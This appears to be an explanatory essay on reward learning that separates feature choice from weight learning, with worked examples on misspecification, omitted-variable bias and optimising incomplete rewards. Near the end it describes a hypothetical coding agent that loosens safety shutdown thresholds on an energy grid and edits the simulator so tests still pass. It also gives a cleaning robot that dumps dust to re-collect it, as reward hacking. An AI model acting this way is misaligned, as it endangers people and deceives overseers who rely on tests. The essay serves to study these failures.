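# Fixing an AI system's concepts before learning human values: how errors in the first stage affect the second

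## The two stages: choosing what can be valued, then learning how much

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that uses evidence, such as demonstrations of a task or choices between two outcomes, to estimate what people want. It produces a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Designers then train a system to make that number large. Roboticists developed many of the methods, and chatbot companies now use similar ones.

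Many of these methods work in two stages. The first stage chooses or learns a representation, which consists of the features, categories or criteria the system uses to describe a situation. The second stage uses people's judgements to determine how much each of these matters. A reward function can refer only to what the representation contains, so the first stage fixes the system's *ontology* (the set of things, properties and distinctions it can represent) before anyone has expressed a preference. If the ontology omits something people care about and the second stage cannot change the ontology, further teaching cannot add what is missing.

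### Learning from demonstrations

Driving shows why anyone would learn a reward instead of writing one down. A good driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, admitted that they could drive competently and still could not say with confidence how to weigh these against each other. They proposed to watch an expert instead, and assumed that the expert's reward has a simple form:

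R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here s is a state of the world, and each wᵢ is the weight on a *feature* φᵢ, a measurable property of a state, action or response that a reward function can take as input. In driving, one feature might be whether the car has just hit another. This is the simplest form of the two-stage split, in which the designer supplies the features and the algorithm learns from the expert how to trade them off.

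To score a whole path ξ, add up the features along it and call the total φ(ξ). The learner also needs some assumption about how people behave. A common one, which Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out, is that people mostly choose good paths but not always the best one:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(w · φ(ξ))

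Bayes' rule then raises the probability of weights that make the observed demonstrations likely. A demonstration enters this formula only through its feature totals, φ(ξ), so two demonstrations with the same totals provide the same evidence, even if they differ in other ways.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm relies on this. It searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose expected feature totals, with later steps counting for less, match the expert's. A policy that matches them closely gets nearly as much reward as the expert under any weights of bounded size, so the algorithm can do well without finding the right weights. But if the true reward includes a term that the features cannot express, the proof allows a shortfall proportional to that term's largest value.

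### Learning from comparisons

Someone who cannot demonstrate a task well can often still say which of two attempts was better. The standard way to turn such answers into a reward is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the two rewards are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance that A is preferred. A gap of one unit in A's favour raises that to 73%, and a gap of three raises it to 95%. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction. Training adjusts the reward function to reduce the loss, −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)), which is about 0.693 when the two options have equal rewards and falls towards zero as the preferred option's reward rises above the other's.

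Language-model developers use the same formula. They collect comparisons between responses and use them to train a *reward model*, a reward function learned from human or AI judgements. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method around the launch of ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune a model to follow instructions, then train a reward model from that checkpoint on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they optimise the instruction-following model against the reward model on another 31,000 prompts.

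The reward model usually keeps the body of the language model and replaces its word-predicting output with a single number. *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural propriety, gives the reward as r = w · h + b, where h is the list of numbers the network computes at the end of the response. This is the linear reward with h in place of φ. Nobody chose the entries of h by hand, and few of them have names.

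### A robot carrying coffee

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk, and its designer has given it two features: distance to the laptop and height above the table. The person who teaches it cares about both. She also wants the coffee kept away from people. She compares two routes, with these average readings:

| Route | Distance to laptop | Height above table | Distance to nearest person |
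|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| B | 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.8 m |

She picks B every time. The robot has no access to the last column, so it scores both routes as 0.6 w₁ + 0.1 w₂. The gap is zero for every choice of w₁ and w₂, so the Bradley–Terry model gives each route a probability of 0.5. More answers would not help the robot learn the weights, because each one adds the same 0.693 to the loss whatever the weights are.

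Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network does not help either, because a network that receives 0.6 and 0.1 for both routes returns the same number for both. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the chosen features restrict which rewards a robot can learn, however expressive the function on top of them. When no setting of a model's parameters matches the truth, the model is *misspecified*. Tracking uncertainty does not solve this by itself, because a learner that spreads its probability over all possible weights assigns none to the possibility that all of them are wrong.

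Real cases are messier than this table because features tend to be correlated. If the person always sits beside the laptop, distance to the laptop will stand in for distance to people, and nobody will notice the missing feature until she moves. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tested a similar case on a real robot arm, with features for efficient motion, the table and the laptop but none for people. They asked 12 participants to keep the cup away from their own bodies. From one starting position, some of the paths also happened to stay away from the laptop, and the algorithm inferred from those a preference for protecting the laptop.

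One could add the missing feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a coffee scene in which the list of relevant features has grown to four: the laptop, the table, the person, and whether the cup is upright. Each feature looks obvious once somebody has named it, but it is hard to know when the list is complete.

### Four first-stage errors

The coffee robot has a *missing feature*, meaning it has no representation of something people care about. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses an old example that doesn't involve distances, a cleaning robot whose reward measures only the dust it collects. Because it has no feature for dust added to the floor, the robot earns the most reward by dumping the dust out and sweeping it up again. A learner can also mistake feedback about a missing feature for feedback about one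 it has. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a woman pushes a robot arm away from her body, but the push also changes the arm's height, and the robot learns to move closer to the table.

A *merged distinction* occurs when the representation gives the same description to two situations that people value differently. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into blocks of 16 by 16, with one feature for each block, so all 256 cells in a block share a weight. This did no harm in their experiment because they had also defined the true reward block by block. But if a single cell contained a hole, no weight could mark it as bad without also marking down the other 255 cells in its block. Merged distinctions overlap with missing features, since any missing feature merges situations that differ only in that respect,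 as routes A and B do. Separate names are still useful because a missing feature suggests adding a new measurement, while a merged distinction suggests dividing an existing category more finely.

A *mismeasured feature* has the right name but inaccurate values. The values may be noisy, as sensor readings usually are, or they may mix in something else. The second problem occurred in the 2020 coffee experiment, where the feature for distance to the table added up the distance at every point along the path. It therefore measured how early the arm came down as well as how close it stayed to the table, and the mathematically best route dropped straight to the tabletop and skimmed along it. Most participants who had to keep the cup close to the table brought it down gradually, which is what most people would mean by the request.

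The last error, a *mismatched concept*, occurs when the person and the machine represent the situation differently. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through a building that she does not know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is open will conclude that she likes the restaurant better. Similarly, if someone stands in a bike lane without noticing that it is one, a naive observer might infer that they want to be hit by a bicycle. In both cases the machine's representation of the street can be perfect. Adding features to it would not help, because the machine wrongly assumes that the person shares that representation.

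### Why designers separate the stages

Given all this, it is fair to ask why anyone fixes the representation first. The main reason is data. From a single demonstration of a cup kept away from a laptop, a learner with no fixed features could conclude that the person likes the cup upright, or is fond of curved paths. A short feature list rules out most such explanations in advance. Abbeel and Ng put a number on the saving. To come within ε of the expert's performance with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe m demonstrations, where

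m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k / δ)

Here k is the number of features and γ sets how much later steps count. The number of states does not appear, so the requirement for the grid depends on its 64 features rather than its 16,384 cells. A feature list lowers the requirement by ruling out most reward functions, but it may also rule out the right one.

Another advantage is that people can read the result. A single score can hide its reasons, because a fluent but false answer and a true but incomplete one may score about the same. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that scores each response for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. The reward is the average of the five, so a developer can see which scores lowered it. Separating the scores did not obviously make the model worse at predicting human preferences. On one test set, the larger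 version picked the preferred response 64.4% of the time, against 56.5% for the best single-score model of similar size. But a score labelled "accuracy" would be just as easy to read if it measured accuracy badly, so readable labels do not show that the measurements are good.

Separate stages also let a designer correct one part and leave the rest alone. If the coffee robot lacks a feature for people, the designer can add it, or have the user teach it, and then relearn the weights over the longer list. The same representation can serve several tasks and users, so the work of building it need not be repeated for each one.

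Mehta and Losey argue that robots will meet tasks nobody planned for, and should not be stuck with the wrong features when that happens. They train a neural network to map states directly to reward, with no feature list. The usual objection is that this needs a lot of varied human data, and that with less the network picks up accidental regularities. A more basic limit is that somebody still has to decide what counts as the state. In their chair-assembly example, the state consists of the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects in the scene. If the state leaves out the temperature of the coffee, a network trained on it cannot learn how much that temperature matters.

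### A matter of degree

So the split is always present to some degree, and its strength varies among language models. *OR Else* (2026) is near the strong end. It freezes a small language model and trains only an added network of about a million parameters on 8,000 comparisons. The added network cannot reward anything the frozen model fails to encode. The combined model agreed with only 60–61% of the comparisons it had trained on, where guessing would give 50%. A poor representation could explain that, but so could noisy judgements or a short training run.

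*CRISP* is near the other end, because it fine-tunes the whole network along with the final weights. Training on the comparisons can therefore change h, and a distinction missing at the start may appear if the answers depend on it and the text contains it. Even so, training starts from a representation learned earlier from other data.

Wang and colleagues take an approach in between. They adapt a language model on 95,017 comparisons, freeze it, and then fit five small linear readouts to scores that two other AI models assigned. Human preferences thus shape the representation before the named dimensions are introduced. In the last step, the designers gave all five dimensions equal weight instead of learning how much each one matters.

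The first stage takes many forms. In robotics it is often a list of hand-chosen features, although Merker and colleagues note that a robot can also learn its features or get them from a language model given a description of the task. A state abstraction groups situations together and treats each group as a single situation. For language models, designers may score responses on named attributes such as helpfulness, or against a *rubric*, a weighted checklist of criteria. A language model can write the rubric instead of a person. The rubric behind Wang and colleagues' five dimensions has 25 criteria, which a language model drafted from 70 pairs of responses. A *constitution* is a written set of principles that developers use to train or judge a model. Other methods use concepts found inside the network. A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a named concept in the network's internal activations,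 and a *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites those activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

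## How wrong or missing features distort the learned weights

When the features are wrong, the second stage still learns the weights that best fit people's judgements among the reward functions those features allow. More data only brings the weights closer to that best fit. The resulting reward function may be close to what people value, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

### The best fit inside the representation

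The arithmetic is easiest if people score outcomes directly, instead of comparing them. Let R* be the true value of an outcome. Least squares chooses the weights that make the average squared gap between w · φ and R* as small as possible. With unlimited data it arrives at

w = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φR*]

where E means the average over the data. If R* really is a weighted sum of the features, this formula returns the true weights. If not, it returns the closest approximation, and what counts as closest depends on which outcomes the data contain.

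The dependence on the data can be severe. Suppose someone wants a cup about one metre from her laptop, near enough to reach and far enough to be safe. Its true value at distance d is 2d − d², which peaks at one metre. The robot's only feature is d, so it can learn only a straight line. If the distances in the data are evenly spread, the best line has these slopes:

| Distances in the data | Learned weight on distance |
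|---|---|
| 0 to 1 m | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 m | 0 |
| 1 to 2 m | −1 |

Depending on the dataset, the robot learns that farther is better, that distance doesn't matter, or that closer is better. Each answer is the best fit to its data. If the model also had a feature for d², all three datasets would give the same weights. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, trace the study of this problem back through the econometrician Halbert White to work in the 1960s. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that the problem comes from the model being wrong in combination with where the inputs fall. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the point to all kinds of regression and defines misspecification as the dependence of the fitted weights on where the inputs fall.

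The learner's error bars can also be wrong. Buja and colleagues fitted a linear model of homelessness to 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. The usual formula, which assumes that the model is right, gave a standard error of 0.32 for the weight on industrial land use. Resampling the data, which doesn't require that assumption, gave 0.58. For some other variables, the usual formula gave standard errors that were too large.

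The same happens when a system learns from comparisons. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO can only learn rewards that the language model's parameters can express. They prove that it finds the one whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often people compared it.

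Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model that can express only rewards of the form (t, −t, 0). This amounts to a single feature with readings of 1, −1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives roughly these results:

| Comparisons that dominate the data | Learned rewards for responses 1, 2 and 3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 3 | 1, −1, 0 | Response 1 |
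| 1 against 2 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | Response 2 |
| All pairs equally | −0.43, 0.43, 0 | Response 2 |

Response 2 is the best, so the first dataset produces the wrong winner, even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Training on this dataset makes the best response less likely and lowers the average true reward below the starting model's. The other two datasets produce the right winner but wrongly rank response 3 above response 1.

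Gopalan and colleagues also tested a repair that adds an adjustable correction for each training response, so that the fit can leave the restricted set. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. Ordinary DPO raised accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1%, while the repaired version raised it to 39.3%. When the training and test questions both came from MMLU-Pro, the gap was smaller, with ordinary DPO at 46.6% and the repaired version at 52.0%. A larger gap when the training and test data differ is consistent with the theory, although the extra parameters may also help for other reasons.

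### A missing feature

Now let the true value of an outcome be 2a + 3b, and suppose the learner has a feature for a but none for b. In the training data, b rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of a. Write b as 0.5a plus a remainder that is unrelated to a, and substitute:

2a + 3(0.5a + remainder) = 3.5a + 3 × remainder

The learned weight on a is therefore 3.5. In general, it equals the true weight on a, plus the true weight on b times the amount b rises with each unit of a. Statisticians call the second term *omitted-variable bias*.

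In the coffee example, a could be the cup's distance from the laptop and b its distance from the person, who usually sits beside the laptop. As long as she stays there, a weight of 3.5 predicts her judgements more accurately than the true weight of 2, so setting the weight to 2 by hand would make the robot's predictions worse.

Then she moves to the other side of the desk, so each metre the cup moves away from the laptop now brings it a metre closer to her. The true effect of a is now 2 − 3 = −1 per metre, but the learned weight is still 3.5, so the robot moves the cup towards her and records a gain of 3.5 for every metre.

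If a and b are unrelated in the data, least squares recovers the correct weight of 2 on a, although the robot still ignores b. The Bradley–Terry model underestimates the weight even then. Suppose people compare options that differ by one unit of a, while b differs by one unit in a random direction. The option with more a wins with probability σ(5) = 0.993 if it also has more b, and σ(−1) = 0.269 if it has less. Overall it wins about 63% of the time, and a model without b fits this with a weight of 0.54 on a. The person seems to care much less about a than she does, or to answer carelessly, so a missing feature can be mistaken for annotator noise.

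*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar problem for language models. It writes the learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable a response really is, s is something that people's past choices happened to reward, and α is between 0 and 1. If q and s go together in the preference data but come apart in use, optimising r can favour responses that are high in s and low in q. The paper constructs a case in which the reward looks predictive during training and yet lowers the true rate of acceptable responses.

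### A noisy feature

A feature can also be present but poorly measured. Its *reliability* is the share of the variation in its readings that comes from the quantity it is supposed to measure. If a reward depends on a single feature, random noise in its readings shrinks the learned weight to the true weight times the reliability, so a true weight of 3 becomes 1.5 at a reliability of 0.5. This effect is called attenuation.

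With several features, part of the lost weight goes elsewhere. Take the same true value, 2a + 3b, and let a and b each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The learner now sees a exactly and sees b with noise:

| Reliability of the readings of b | Learned weight on a | Learned weight on b |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.86 | 1.29 |
| 0.2 | 3.26 | 0.47 |
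| 0 | 3.50 | 0 |

At a reliability of 0.5, the learner gets the priorities backwards, and the weight on a is more than twice the weight on b. The weight on b has also fallen by more than half, because a now predicts some of the variation in the scores that b would otherwise predict. The last row matches the missing-feature case, with the same weight of 3.5. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (Yu, Zoh and colleagues, 2024) describes the same limit, where growing noise makes the variable equivalent to the output of a random number generator and including it in the model accomplishes nothing.

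Measurement error can create apparent effects as well as shrink real ones, though many epidemiologists assume it only shrinks them. If a had no value in this example, the learner would still give it a weight of 0.86 at a reliability of 0.5. If people mildly disliked a, with a true weight of −0.5, the learned weight would be +0.36. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* also concludes that errors in related variables can push an estimate in either direction in medical data.

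In this example, improving only b reduces the false weight on a. But if both features are noisy and improve together, the false weight can rise before it falls. Suppose again that a has no value. When both reliabilities are zero, a receives no weight. As they rise together, its false weight grows to about 0.40 at a reliability of 0.54, then falls back to zero. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* finds a similar rise and fall in partial correlations, but only when the two reliabilities are tied together. This suggests improving the worst feature first, at least when the others are already good.

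All of this assumes random noise. Yu and colleagues warn that if the errors are related to other things in the model, nobody can predict the direction of the bias without knowing how the errors arise. For example, a score for accuracy might also rise when a response sounds confident. If accuracy and confidence are unrelated and each accounts for half of the score's variation, the learned weight is half the true weight on accuracy, as with random noise. But unlike random noise, confidence is something a language model can increase. If the true weight on accuracy is 3, each unit of confidence adds 1.5 to the reward, although people do not value it, so the damage can grow as training continues.

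### What if the features are nearly right?

The errors in these examples are large. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) work out how much harm small errors do. In their setting, a learner must choose one of k actions, each described by d features. One set of weights on the features predicts the true reward of every action to within ε. The learner can try any action and see its exact reward, and its goal is to find a good action without trying them all.

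They show that about 4d log log d + 16 tries are enough to find an action whose reward is within roughly 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. The loss is therefore of order ε√d. With ε = 0.01 and d = 100, ε√d is 0.1, or ten times the error in the features. With its constants included, the formula guarantees a loss of at most about 0.30 after about 630 tries.

The √d arises because small errors can add up. Suppose there are 100 features and the learner tries 100 actions, each with a reading of 1 on a different feature and 0 on the rest. Each try reveals one weight, with an error of up to 0.01. Now consider an action with a reading of 0.1 on every feature, which gives its feature vector the same length as the others. If every weight is off by the full 0.01 in the same direction, the action's predicted reward is wrong by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is ε√d for ε = 0.01 and d = 100.

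Real actions are rarely arranged so neatly, so the general proof needs a rule for choosing which ones to try. Let G be a weighted average of aaᵀ over the tried actions, where a is an action's feature vector. The error in predicting an action with features b, apart from that action's own ε, is at most ε√(bᵀG⁻¹b). The quantity under the root measures how far b extends beyond what the learner has tried. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some choice of actions and weights keeps this quantity at or below d for every action. No choice can achieve a smaller maximum, because the quantity's weighted average over the tried actions is always exactly d. Keeping the number of tries small raises the bound on this quantity from d to 2d.

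For some sets of features, even a cleverer method would have to try nearly every action to get the loss down to ε itself. A space with many dimensions can hold an enormous number of unit vectors that are almost at right angles to each other. Suppose each action has one of these vectors as its features, and one secret action has a reward of 1 while all the others have 0. If the weights equal the secret action's vector, the weighted sum is 1 for that action and close to 0 for the rest, so the features are good by the definition above. But trying a wrong action returns 0 and eliminates only that action, so the learner needs (k + 1)/2 tries on average in the worst case. Feature vectors drawn at random can have this property, so the problem can arise without anyone designing the features to cause it.

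The lower bound is steep, but it weakens quickly as the target loosens. To guarantee a loss of at most δ, where δ is greater than ε, the number of tries can be at least

½ exp((d − 1)/8 × (ε/δ)²)

For 100 features, this number is about 118,000 when δ is barely above ε, but only 11 when δ is twice ε. For 1,000 features and δ still twice ε, it is more than ten trillion. The result matters little for a reward built from a handful of named scores, since √d is about 2.2 for five scores, but √d is 64 for a reward that is linear in 4,096 entries of a language model's final layer.

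A learner can predict rewards accurately on average and still make large errors on some actions. Lattimore and colleagues note that if new actions come from the same source as the training data, the average squared prediction error from n examples is of order d/n + ε², so d does not multiply ε, the error in the features. In the worst case, the feature error is multiplied by √d. The worst case matters because a learner that picks the action with the highest predicted reward may pick one whose errors combine to inflate the prediction.

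Planning over many steps makes the guarantee weaker still, by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ sets how much later steps count. At γ = 0.9, the factor is 100. With the same ε and d, the guarantee is then uninformative because it allows a loss as large as the total reward available.

If only a few of the features matter, the learner can do better. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, show that when s of the d features have non-zero weights, on the order of (d/ε)ˢ tries reduce the loss to order ε. For 100 features and ε = 0.01, this is around a hundred million tries for two relevant features and a trillion for three, which is too many if each try is a question to a person.

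These theorems also assume that ε is small for every action. Leaving out b in the earlier example breaks that assumption even before taking √d into account. If b can be anywhere from −1 to 1 whatever the value of a, any function of a alone will be off by at least 3 for some action.

### Wrong values that still lead to good choices

A system may not need accurate values, however, if it only has to choose the right action. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives conditions under which inaccurate values still lead to the right choice. In its simplest example, two actions have true rewards of 20 and 18, and the only feature equals 3 for the first action and 1 for the second. Fitting the first action alone gives a weight of 20/3 ≈ 6.7, fitting the second alone gives 18, and any mixture of data gives a weight in between. A weight of 12, for instance, predicts rewards of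 36 and 12. Both predictions are badly wrong, but the learner still picks the better action. Whatever the weight, at least one prediction is off by 8.5 or more, although the true rewards differ by only 2.

If the true rewards are swapped to 18 and 20, the weight lies between 6 and 20, so the learner still picks the first action, which is now the worse one. No amount of data will change that. As long as both rewards are positive, the feature readings alone determine the choice. The learner did well in the original case because the designer's feature already put the two actions in the right order.

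For d features, the general condition is that the truly best action must rank first under every set of weights that exactly reproduces the true rewards of d actions with independent features. Least squares on any mixture of data gives a weighted average of these sets of weights, so if the condition holds, the learner will choose correctly whichever actions it observed most. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that two standard algorithms then have *regret* (the true value lost by not following the best available policy) that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. In their simulations, a problem with a feature error of 9.02 produced less regret than one with an error of 0.23, because the difference in reward between the best and worst actions was smaller in the first.

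A misspecified reward does not always lead to bad behaviour. If there are only a few options, and the features put the best one clearly ahead, a wide range of wrong weights will still rank it first. This may well be true of a reward model that only has to rank a useful answer above gibberish.

The condition is much harder to satisfy in the cases that make people worry about value learning. It fails whenever the best action has the same features as a worse one, as with routes A and B in the coffee example. It also fails when the best action's features lie between those of two others. In one of the paper's examples, three actions have features (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7), and no weights can put the middle one first. Similarly, if a robot measures only distance and someone wants the cup at one metre, no weight can rank that above both half a metre and a metre and a half.

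When the situation varies, a single set of weights must also produce the best action in every situation. In the missing-feature example, each unit of a was worth 3.5 while the person sat by the laptop and −1 after she moved. If the robot has to decide whether to move the cup farther from the laptop, no single weight on a will lead it to choose correctly in both situations.

A designer also cannot easily check the condition in advance. With 100 actions and 10 features, there are about 17 trillion sets to examine, and the check requires the true rewards, which value learning is supposed to discover. Banerjee and Gopalan present their result as an explanation of why misspecified learners sometimes succeed, not as a way to build better features. The result also applies to a fixed list of actions. A system that searches for new actions can lose the protection as soon as it finds one that has the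 same features as the best action but is worse in a way the features do not record.

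## What optimising the learned reward does to whatever was left out

Developers usually train a policy to maximise the learned reward. The policy can then learn to reach high-scoring states by sacrificing something the reward omits. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the measured reward rises while performance on the intended goal gets worse.

### A budget shared by everything people value

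*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes a world with L attributes, where people always prefer more of each. A robot keeps changing this world to increase a reward that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. Every attribute uses up some of a shared resource, so once the resource runs out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

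Their first theorem is that if the world settles at a state that maximises the reward, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If some omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource without changing the reward, which does not depend on that attribute. Using the freed resource on an attribute that the reward does include would then increase the reward, so the state could not have been a maximum. Giving an attribute zero weight is therefore enough to drive it to its minimum, even without a penalty on it.

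The main example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Let the minimum of each be zero. The best state sets each attribute to 5, for a true value of 20.

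Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. That reward is largest at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), which is worth 14.1. Suppose the system starts from a chronological feed at (1, 1, 7, 7), and training raises the first two attributes evenly at the expense of the other two:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True value |
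|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

Training on the incomplete reward raises the true value at first, then lowers it below its starting point. Anyone watching only the reward would see steady progress throughout. The last step has the worst trade-off, with the reward rising by only 1% while the true value falls by 1.9. Near the end, each small gain in revenue reduces diversity by about seven times as much.

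The loss also depends on what the omitted attributes are worth. In this example, a reward that covers J attributes leads to a state worth 10√J, so covering three of the four gives 17.3. With 100 such attributes and the same budget, leaving one out would reduce the value by only 0.5%. A missing attribute does great harm only if people lose a lot when it falls to its minimum.

### How bad can it get?

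Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition for unlimited harm. The condition is that, for any level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worth less than u. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete reward can push the true value below any level, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

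The recommendation example cannot show this, because the square of an attribute grows again as the attribute falls below zero. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a better constraint. The two attributes are happiness, x, and beauty, y, with a true value of x + y and the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The reward is x alone. If the minimum of y is zero, the robot ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a true value of about 4.25. If the minimum of y is −10, the robot gains another 0.07 of x, but the true value falls to about −5.7.

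Neth argues that the compactness condition is the wrong one. Even when it holds, a high enough minimum can prevent the harm. With a minimum of zero, starting at (3, 3) loses value, but starting at (2, 2) gains a little. The condition also excludes every value function with a worst possible level, although people can reasonably believe there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem then implies that full optimisation ends in a state worse than the starting one. In the recommendation example, every starting state worth more than 17.3 meets the condition. The starting state (1, 1, 7, 7) does not meet it but also ends up worse, so the condition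 is sufficient but not necessary. Actual Balance is probably the more useful of the two conditions in practice, because people can often judge whether anything would compensate them for losing an attribute entirely.

### When the harm does not follow

The proof of the first theorem assumes that the attributes compete. If lowering an omitted attribute frees no resources for the rewarded ones, the robot has no reason to lower it or to protect it. Competition can also be harmless when the trade increases the true value. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y and the reward is y alone. The robot puts everything into y, which also maximises the true value.

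The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises completely. In the table, a system that stopped at a reward of 10 would have reached the best possible state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general result of this kind, Goldilocks' Law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. However tight the limit on how much information a reward can carry about what people want, some reward within that limit, optimised to a limited degree, does better than the best policy chosen with no information. This requires only that some uninformed policies could turn out better than others. A designer cannot use the result to decide when to stop, because the designer cannot see the true-value column.

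Marklund and colleagues also prove that a very capable system will cause a catastrophe unless its reward encodes a great deal of information about people's preferences. In their hypothetical example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. But the proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, except within known groups of equally good outcomes. Good features are useful because they let a system use what it learns about one outcome to judge others, so the result applies less clearly to a reward built on them.

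Including every attribute does not remove the danger either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that increase with everything people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Such a reward can lead to the worst state on the Pareto frontier, which is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. In the recommendation example, that state has a single attribute at 10 and is worth 10. With weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the system reaches a state worth 12.8, which is worse than the result of omitting two attributes. So a bad feature set biases the weights before any optimisation, and that bias can matter as much as the omission itself.

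### Limiting impact and updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing the omitted attributes. If the robot starts at (1, 1, 6, 6), which is worth 14, and holds diversity and well-being at 6, it can raise the other two attributes to 3.74 each and reach 19.5. If it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), it can't raise them, because the budget is already spent. The harder problem is that the robot must hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down.

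The other remedy is to change the reward as the world changes. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the value people gain from a little more of it, divided by the resources needed to produce it. At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement are seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so the designer should reward the first two. Beyond (5, 5, 5, 5) the order reverses, and the designer should stop or switch. For small enough steps, rewarding the most sensitive attributes guarantees an improvement, as long as the robot never wastes resources. Without that assumption, the only safe choice is to turn the robot off at once.

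Combining the remedies works best. At each step, the designer rewards only the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, while the system holds the rest constant. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the system could first trade diversity for revenue until both reach 5, then trade well-being for engagement in the same way. It would then be at the true optimum, even though its reward never covered more than two attributes at a time.

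Neth objects that this requires the designer to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and people use incomplete rewards because they cannot do that. If the system has no representation of community well-being, the designer cannot switch the reward to it when its turn comes. Neth suggests a less demanding rule of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse overall and looking for a better reward. The designer then needs to judge only roughly whether things are getting better or worse, but harm may appear late, and it may be hard to tell whether the system caused it.

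### Low error does not guarantee low regret

The reward in the recommendation example lacks something people value, but a learned reward can also fail when its features are complete, because the training data rarely cover every situation a policy might reach. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error–regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure error as the average gap between learned and true reward on the data distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. They scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

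They first prove something reassuring. If the data give every possible action in every state some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. To keep regret below L, it is enough that

error < (c / √2) · p · L

where p is the probability of the rarest state and action in the data, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the task. The limit is nearly tight, since no guarantee can allow an error more than √2 times as large.

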